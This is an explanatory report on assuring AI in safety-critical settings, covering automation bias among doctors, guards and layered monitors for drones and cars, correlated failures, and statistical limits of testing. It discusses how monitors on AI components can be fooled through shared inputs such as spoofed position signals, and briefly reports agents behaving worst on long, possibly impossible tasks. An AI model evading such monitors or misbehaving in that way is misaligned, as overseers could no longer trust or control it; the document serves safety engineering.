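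These readings can also both be true. Mother Jones points out that much digital infrastructure runs on years-old code, and that AI is now uncovering decades' worth of vulnerabilities in it within months. Old systems may therefore need the most patches and be the hardest to patch without breaking something. Government officials say the November outages were not connected, but even unrelated failures can result from the same pressure to hurry. Researchers could measure the effect of that pressure by comparing the number of outages that followed urgent security patches in 2025 and 2026.

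### Patching now or testing first

Hurrying patches could still be justified even if it caused more outages, because an unpatched system might be attacked. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, compares the problem to a cracked bridge. He told Forlini that closing the bridge for repairs is disruptive, but a collapse would be worse.

Whether to patch at once or test first depends on how likely an outage and a break-in are, and how much harm each would do. Suppose a hospital can install a patch today with a 5 per cent chance of causing an outage, or spend a week testing it and reduce that chance to 1 per cent. If a break-in would do ten times as much harm as an outage, testing reduces the expected harm only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.4 per cent. Attackers with AI tools may be able to exploit a newly published flaw within days,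 which could easily push the chance above that level. In that case, the hospital should patch at once, accept more outages, and prepare for them, for example by keeping the old version ready to restore.

Jason Henderson, who leads the core of Microsoft 365, set a goal of safely deploying urgent security fixes worldwide within an hour of detection. In a separate incident, an urgent fix took five to six days to reach every server. A slow rollout gives attackers more time, but it also limits the damage from a bad fix. If a defect takes six hours of use to appear, a steady six-day rollout would have reached about 4 per cent of servers by then, while a one-hour rollout would have reached all of them.

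The company is also working on load shedding, in which overloaded servers refuse some requests so they can keep answering the rest. This might have kept part of the service running on 12 November when traffic moved from failed servers to the remaining ones, even though nobody yet knew about the defect.

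## People, monitors and backups as checks on AI

Checks on an AI component can limit the harm from a defect that nobody has found. A doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis, a monitor can block a dangerous command, and a backup can take over from a system that has stopped.

How much a check helps depends on how it performs in the cases the AI gets wrong:

P(error gets through) = P(AI is wrong) × P(check fails | AI is wrong)

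Suppose an AI is wrong in one case in 100 and a check on it also fails in one case in 100. If the two fail independently, an error gets through once in 10,000 cases. But a case that causes the AI to err may also cause the check to fail. If the check fails in half of the cases the AI gets wrong, an error gets through once in 200 cases. The check could still have an overall failure rate of one in 100, so testing it separately from the AI would not reveal the problem.

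### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. In mid-2025 each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70 per cent of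 the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group given some flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnoses were right in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, their reasoning scores on the other three differed by about 23 points.

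The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of helpful advice. The distinction matters because a doctor misled by the AI is no longer an independent check on it, while one who merely lacks its help still is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a comparison without AI. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

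*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
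|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose a real AI component gave a wrong suggestion for 5 per cent of mammograms. A radiologist who was right 82 per cent of the time regardless of the suggestion would leave AI errors uncorrected in 0.9 per cent of all mammograms. On the table's figures, very experienced radiologists would leave them in 2.7 per cent and inexperienced ones in 4.0 per cent, so inexperienced radiologists would correct only a fifth of the AI's errors. The review cautions against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

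Doctors may defer to AI for reasons other than carelessness. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that an expert who wrongly overrules an AI has to defend that decision, so agreeing may seem less risky. People also defer more when an output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Explanations from the AI do not reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

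A more specific warning may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of its recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

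The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for those models to make the same mistakes. In a hospital, an unusual case might mislead both ChatGPT and the three rating models, and the light would then be green. The trial is good evidence that physicians act on accurate warnings, but it doesn't show how often other models would flag errors that arise naturally.

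### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

People who rely on automation may also become worse at doing the task without it. This could make them less able to review the AI's output and to take over when it stops working.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the equipment switched the AI on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the introduction. They left out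 the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for differences in patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had about 28 years of experience on average.

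However, the total number of examinations in the study also rose, from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the extra work could have left doctors tired or short of time. He also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits instead.

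Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not record withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends looking while drawing the camera back out. A shorter look could lower the detection rate without any loss of skill. Zhou also thinks the patients before and after probably differed in ways the adjustment missed. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

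Another reason for caution is that the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3 per cent, also below the 28.4 per cent from before the software arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 points. If the doctors had lost only their ability to work unaided, their results with AI should have been better than their old results without it. A change in patients or workload, or a general decline in the doctors' attention, could have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

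The fall may also have had little effect on how often doctors found the most dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent and reports that a prospective trial found neither a gain nor a loss. A hospital could check its own doctors by switching the AI off on some days and tracking their results over several years.

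### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden's MASAI trial shows that people can do very well with AI support. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. According to Lund University, software in the trial's AI group gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard-reading group had 52,872, all of whom joined between April 2021 and December 2022.

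*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover interval cancers, those diagnosed between one screening and the next. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at the screening, and others grew afterward. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women. The trial met its aim of showing that AI support was no worse than standard reading. Chance could easily produce a difference of 11 women, so the result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

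Radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers at screening and had 44 per cent less reading work, with no increase in false positives, according to earlier results summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Sensitivity was 73.8 per cent with standard reading, and the trial's other figures imply about 80 per cent with AI. The difference was statistically significant, according to epocrates. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

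These results are compatible with strong automation bias. MASAI measured all the cases together, with the AI making errors at its natural rate, whereas the experiments by Dratsch and colleagues and in Pakistan focused on how people responded to errors that researchers had planted. Suppose a radiologist rates 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when working alone, 90 per cent when the AI's suggestion is correct and 30 per cent when it is wrong. The radiologist's accuracy with AI is then 87 per cent if 5 per cent of suggestions are wrong, but 72 per cent if 30 per cent are wrong. In this example, AI reduces accuracy when more than one suggestion in six is wrong.

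The hospital in this example would be right to use the AI at a 5 per cent error rate, but it shouldn't count on the radiologist to catch the errors. If a new scanner made the AI less accurate, the radiologist's results would get worse too.

It probably also helped that at least one radiologist at the Swedish hospitals still read each mammogram, and that the AI directed the second reading to the women at highest risk. The trial doesn't show how well the radiologists would read mammograms without AI after years of using it.

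### A guard on an unmanned aircraft

A guard applies the same rule however much people have come to trust the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that an AI component flies and that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A guard for it could work as follows:

1. Before the flight, engineers enter the boundary of the airspace.
2. During the flight, a conventional navigation system supplies the aircraft's position, speed and direction.
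3. Several times a second, the guard calculates whether the aircraft still has enough room to turn before the boundary.
4. If the room is running out, the guard cuts off the AI's commands, and a conventional guidance system turns the aircraft back.

An aircraft flying straight at the boundary at speed v needs a distance of v² / (g × tan φ) to turn parallel to it, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 30 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, that is about 159 metres. Allowing one second for the guard to act adds 30 metres, and an error in the measured position might add 10, so the guard has to intervene about 200 metres from the boundary. A strong wind towards the boundary would require more distance.

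This calculation does not depend on how the AI works. The guard turns the aircraft back whether the AI has misread an image, followed an attacker's instruction or learned unsafe behavior in training. Engineers can specify, read and test the guard with conventional methods, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a sufficiently well-assured guard can support very strong claims about the whole system.

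The engineers still have to look for shared causes of failure. If the AI and the guard both get the aircraft's position from the same satellite receiver, an attacker who feeds that receiver a false signal can give both a wrong position. The guard also protects only against the hazard it was built for, so an aircraft well inside the boundary can still hit another aircraft. Turning back can also create a hazard if another aircraft is behind.

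### Guarding the AI or making it trustworthy

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two approaches to assurance. In their own, the dependability perspective, engineers place as little trust as possible in a system's AI components and surround them with simpler parts that they can assure. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to justify confidence in the AI itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and examination of the model.

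With the first approach, developers must argue in the safety case that the guard will keep the aircraft inside the boundary whatever the AI does. With the second, they must argue that the AI will almost never direct the aircraft outside it. The second claim is much harder to support, because the evidence has to cover everything the AI might encounter. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, along which the safety case relies more or less on the quality of the AI. They compare the guarded approach with an older practice of building critical systems around bought-in software of uncertain origin.

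*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* criticizes company and national safety frameworks that respond to a dangerous model only by adjusting the model, which it compares to a fox guarding the henhouse. The adjusted model is still a learned component that nobody fully understands, so the reason for doubting the original still applies.

*Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in software, illustrates the same point with safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas at a set pressure can make even a tank with thinner walls safe. Improving a model's accuracy is like thickening the walls. It makes errors rarer but does nothing to limit the harm from those that remain.

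The AI's accuracy still matters in a guarded system. Suppose the AI heads for the boundary of the aircraft's airspace once in 100 flights, and the guard fails to stop it once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, the aircraft leaves its airspace once in a million flights. If the AI heads for the boundary only once in 1,000 flights, that falls to once in ten million. The more accurate AI also causes far fewer abrupt turns, so the operator has less reason to switch the guard off. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work on making AI more reliable for such purposes, but they do not want the system's safety to depend on that reliability.

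### When the guard needs AI to see

A navigation system can supply all the data the aircraft's guard needs, but a self-driving car's guard also needs the positions of other people. The rule for when to brake can come from physics. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs v² / 2a, or about 29 metres, to stop. If the AI would keep going with an obstacle 35 metres ahead, the guard can apply the brakes.

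The 35-metre distance usually comes from perception software trained on data. If that software misses a pedestrian, the guard's input shows an empty road, so the guard applies its rule correctly and lets the car drive on. Engineers may have assured every line of the guard's code, but it still fails for the same reason as the component it was checking. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that nobody yet knows how to give strong assurance for this kind of perception, so both of their approaches are needed.

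One option is to give the guard a simpler view of the world, as an automatic braking system does when it uses radar and conventional software to detect obstacles directly ahead. Such a guard can be largely independent of the AI, but it covers only some of the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a classification of 5.9 million US accidents into 37 categories, and braking for an obstacle straight ahead would not address every category. The American Automobile Association found that the braking systems it tested did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A more sensitive guard would stop the car unnecessarily more often, and the AI would have to avoid some safe manoeuvres that would set it off.

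Another way is to give the guard its own AI perception, with a simpler task. The main software has to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go, but the guard could treat both as objects and keep the car well away from them. A guard that ignored categories might have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded its record of the woman's movement each time it reclassified her. But Bloomfield and Rushby find it hard to justify the intuition that a simpler model is more trustworthy, because both systems may fail in the same strange scene. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian beneath a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a scene.

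They therefore propose combining the two kinds of guard in layers, as nuclear power stations usually do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system acts when the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if the others fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest standard. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

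In a car, the middle layer could be a safety system with its own AI perception, and the last layer could be a conventional emergency brake. If the main software classifies an object as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the emergency brake would stop the car violently at close range. The safety system, which detects only an unidentified object, could change lanes well before the brake is needed. The car might also need different emergency brakes for different conditions, such as one with radar for heavy traffic and one with cameras for fast roads. Another assured component would then have to choose between them.

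The last layer provides the strong assurance in this design, so that assurance covers only hazards that a simple braking system can detect and resolve. The car may still depend on the two layers that use AI to avoid a pedestrian who steps out from the side at a junction. In some cases, designers can avoid the problem by changing the system's task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own closed track, where it does not need to recognise other road users.

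### Backups that fail together

A backup does the same job as the main system and takes over when it fails. Engineers call each of the two a channel. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Engineers often allow for common-cause failures by assuming that a share β of each channel's failures has a cause that also disables the other:

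P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the chance that one channel fails on a given demand. If p is one in 1,000, even a small share makes a large difference.

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Both channels fail | Improvement over a single channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 demands | 1,000 times |
| 1% | Once in about 91,000 | 91 times |
| 10% | Once in about 10,000 | 10 times |
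| 50% | Once in about 2,000 | 2 times |

When a tenth of failures have a cause that disables both channels, nearly all double failures come from that tenth. A third channel would not help much if the same cause disabled it too. Making each channel ten times more reliable would make double failures only ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer if the channels were independent.

Shared causes can be obvious, such as a power supply that feeds both channels. Engineers once hoped to avoid shared software faults by having separate teams write programs to the same specification. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this approach in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, running 27 versions of a program on a million test cases each. Students at two universities had independently written the versions, which used radar data to decide whether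 to launch an interceptor against a missile.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test roughly 130 times. They actually did so 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. Some inputs were difficult enough that several programmers made mistakes on them without having copied each other's work.

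The experiment shows that developing programs separately is not enough to justify multiplying their failure rates. A system that compared the programs' answers could still have caught many of the errors. Bloomfield and Rushby take a similar position on AI. They have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but they see no feasible way to confirm that failures are independent, and developers seem to keep finding new difficult cases as they examine more.

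Language models may have even more in common than the programs did, since their developers train them on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

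A hospital that has a second model check the first could therefore get much less protection than it expects. Suppose two models each get 10 per cent of four-option questions wrong, and the hospital sends every disagreement to a doctor. If the models erred independently and picked their wrong answers at random, they would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3 per cent of questions. If half of each model's errors fall on questions the other also gets wrong, and the two give the same answer on 60 per cent of those questions, the figure is 3 per cent. The comparison would still catch seven in ten of the first model's errors, but it would miss nine times as many as the hospital had planned for.

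The 60 per cent figure may somewhat overstate the problem. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake, and this should happen most often with accurate models. Multiple-choice questions also have only a few wrong answers, whereas two models writing a clinical note could go wrong in many ways. Still, buying the second model from a different company is clearly not enough to ensure that its errors are independent of the first model's. A rule written by a pharmacist, such as a maximum dose, is more likely to be independent, but it will miss a silent error that stays below the maximum.

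### Guidance for industrial control systems

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical machinery, such as pumps, valves and turbines. The guidance is for organisations that run this technology and has no legal force of its own.

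Under the guidance, people remain responsible for safety. It advises operators to keep a person involved in decisions that could affect safety, and not to let language models make those decisions. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends that AI components be able to fail without disrupting critical operations, and that operators include AI failures in their incident response plans.

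These requirements are sensible, but a plant could meet them on paper without becoming much safer. An operator who approves every pump setting the AI recommends is involved in the decision, but may be no better at spotting a wrong setting than the radiologists were at spotting a wrong rating. The operator would be a better check with a separate source of information, such as a pressure gauge that the AI doesn't read, and enough time to look at it. A conventional limit on the pump can block the most dangerous settings without relying on the operator to notice them.

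Manual control has a similar weakness as a fallback, because staff who have not run the plant by hand for two years will be out of practice when the AI fails. The plant may also depend on the AI in ways nobody recorded, for instance if the AI filters the sensor readings on the operators' screens. A company can find such problems by running the plant without AI for a whole shift, when demand is low and engineers are ready to switch the AI back on.

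## Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Running a plant for a shift without its AI would probably reveal a problem that appears every few hours but would almost certainly miss one that appears every ten years. Engineers have to test for longer to rule out rarer failures, and the strictest requirements would take far longer to test than anyone could manage.

### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails in a share p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need so many failure-free tests that a component with a rate of p would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time:

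(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. At 95 per cent confidence, ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 takes about 300 tests without a failure, and ruling out one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule also works for hours of operation if a failure is equally likely in every hour.

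| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | One copy running | 1,000 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row is roughly aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. The general safety standard IEC 61508 contains the same figure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the standard that requires 3 billion failure-free hours, at 95 per cent confidence, before existing software that runs continuously can qualify for the highest safety integrity level.

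Two papers from 1993 explained what this means for critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than the limit in the last row. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

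Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different method. They asked what an observer with no earlier knowledge of a system should expect after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. Its chance of lasting another billion hours is about one in a million. An observer who already had good reasons to trust the system could be more confident, but the 1,000 hours would add very little to that confidence.

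### Why the limit applies to all software

This arithmetic does not depend on machine learning. Both papers are about conventional programs, and Littlewood and Strigini extend the argument to any design complex enough to contain undiscovered mistakes, including one built entirely from hardware. When testing is the only evidence, a very low failure rate is therefore no harder to show for an AI component than for a conventional autopilot. Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks, whatever the technology.

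Butler and Finelli estimated how long it would take to reach a very low failure rate by testing a program and fixing each fault found. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent over six successive versions of a program. A flight control system needs a rate of about three failures in a million billion inputs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

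Testers first find and remove the faults that cause failures most often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these faults takes enormous effort and hardly improves the program.

Simulation can speed up testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system makes one decision a day and engineers can test each decision in a tenth of a second, testing to the strictest level would take about 16 months. But a flight control computer processes ten or more inputs a second, so testing each one in a tenth of a second saves no time. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now run far more simulated tests, but point out that other doubts then become more important.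 The simulator may not match real conditions, and the program that marks each answer right or wrong may make mistakes.

Marking is especially laborious for many AI components because a person has to supply the right answer. To rule out a misreading rate of one in 100 million photographs, engineers would need 300 million labelled photographs. At ten seconds each, labelling them would take about 460 people a full year. The labellers would also have to make far fewer mistakes than the component, or most of the apparent failures would be labelling mistakes.

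### How far a self-driving car must drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to cars. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the death rate for driverless cars is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

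Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers, or measuring their death rate precisely, takes longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths. Safer cars would have to drive even further, because there would be fewer deaths to count. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

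*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind from RAND (Kalra and Paddock's institution), Mobileye and Volvo rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters for a fleet with only a few deaths. In that case the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives the distance needed to match the human rate. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula. It also matters little for RAND's estimate that showing a 20 per cent improvement takes 5 billion miles, since a fleet with that improvement would still have more than 40 deaths over that distance.

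| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

### Waymo's crash record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its rates imply roughly these numbers of crashes over the same distance:

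| Outcome of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. If Waymo's cars averaged eight serious crashes over this distance, they would have three or fewer only about 4 per cent of the time. Even eight would be 86 per cent below the human figure.

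The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the places where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly 74 per cent. Waymo does not correct the human figures for serious-injury crashes or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

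Waymo still can't adjust the comparison for time of day, because the traffic counts are annual averages. The human drivers include people who were drunk or distracted, so the comparison measures Waymo against current traffic, not against a careful driver. The human drivers also have older cars on average, but this explains little of the gap in injury claims. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

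Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the record is weak evidence about country roads or snow. Waymo has so far driven too few freeway miles for a comparison there. Waymo has a stake in the result, but its main methods have passed peer review, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

The record does not yet show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it includes them in the "serious injury or worse" category. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would be slightly short of the 275 million miles they require, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million.

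That comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national rate divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle, while any crash involving a Waymo car counts in full against Waymo's miles alone. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one crash in 100. A fair benchmark would count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on similar streets, which would give a higher human rate than the national count of crashes per mile.

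The large reduction in serious crashes makes a reduction in deaths likely, because many of the same causes, such as speeding and drunk driving, lead to both. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused all these crashes, and a driverless car could kill through errors that people rarely make, such as dragging a pedestrian, as a Cruise taxi did in San Francisco. Three serious crashes might be too few to include such an error.

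### Tests that do not match use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the cases the system will handle in service. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. A low error rate in one hospital, for instance, may not hold in another. A long service record does not protect against a change in conditions either. For example, Microsoft's faulty gateway fix had run worldwide for more than three months before heavy traffic triggered the defect.

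Daniels and Tudor give an example from conventional software. Suppose a program cannot handle 29 February and starts running on 1 March 2016. By 28 February 2020 it has run for about 35,000 hours without a failure, and the next day it fails. Correctly applying the rule of three to those 35,000 hours would support a claim of less than one failure in about 11,700 hours, even though they included no leap day.

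They also doubt that running a million copies for one hour is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. A counter that overflows after a week of use would never overflow in the one-hour runs. Agents are similarly hard to test because their earlier actions affect their later ones. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on tasks that may have been impossible, so thousands of short tests might not have revealed the behaviour.

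Engineers can also overestimate how many independent tests they have done. A camera that records 30 pictures a second collects 3,000 in 100 seconds. But if a pedestrian's dark coat causes the software to make an error in one picture, it will probably do so in the next. Those pictures may amount to only a few independent tests, far fewer than the 3,000 needed to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000.

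It may be unclear what a fair sample for a general-purpose language model would contain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that nobody can properly evaluate a model's risks without a defined operating domain, because the model has too many possible uses. A hospital can partly solve this by restricting the model to one task, such as summarising discharge letters, and testing it on a random sample of its own letters.

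### Evidence after an update

Test results apply to the version tested. According to Daniels and Tudor, developers must restart the count after any change to the software unless they can justify keeping the earlier results. If they can show that a change affects only the colour of a button, they can reasonably keep the results for the braking software. Keeping earlier results is hard to justify for a retrained neural network, because retraining can alter any of its learned numbers.

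Even a small chance of a bad update can outweigh years of good results. Suppose a system meets the limit of one failure in a billion hours, and an update has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a fault that causes a failure once in a million hours. The expected failure rate after the update is at least one in 100 million hours, ten times the limit. Littlewood and Strigini likewise point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much damage that fault could do.

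Waymo combines the crashes of all its software releases because separating the releases would leave too few miles for each. It points out that researchers commonly group different versions of a safety feature, and that recent miles make up a growing share of its total. The combined figure is a fair measure of what the fleet has done so far, but it is weaker evidence about the version now on the road, because an update can introduce a new problem. In 2025, for example, one release made cars drive past stopped school buses.

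Waymo can learn fairly quickly whether a new release injures more people, but not whether it kills more, because deaths are much rarer. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the next three months. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over that distance. If a release stayed in use for those three months and had none, its rate would be at least 70 per cent lower, with 95 per cent confidence. But 50 million miles without a death would rule out only a rate above six deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate.

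### Leaked test questions

A test should also measure how a component handles cases it hasn't seen. But language models train on so much public text that their training data may include the questions and answers of a published test. A model can then repeat a memorised answer, which isn't evidence that it could answer a new question.

Suppose a model answers 3,000 medical questions without an error. If all the questions were new to it, the result supports an error rate below one in 1,000. If 2,400 of them were in its training text, only the other 600 count as evidence, and they support a rate below one in 200. A hospital that buys the model usually can't tell how many of the questions were in the training text.

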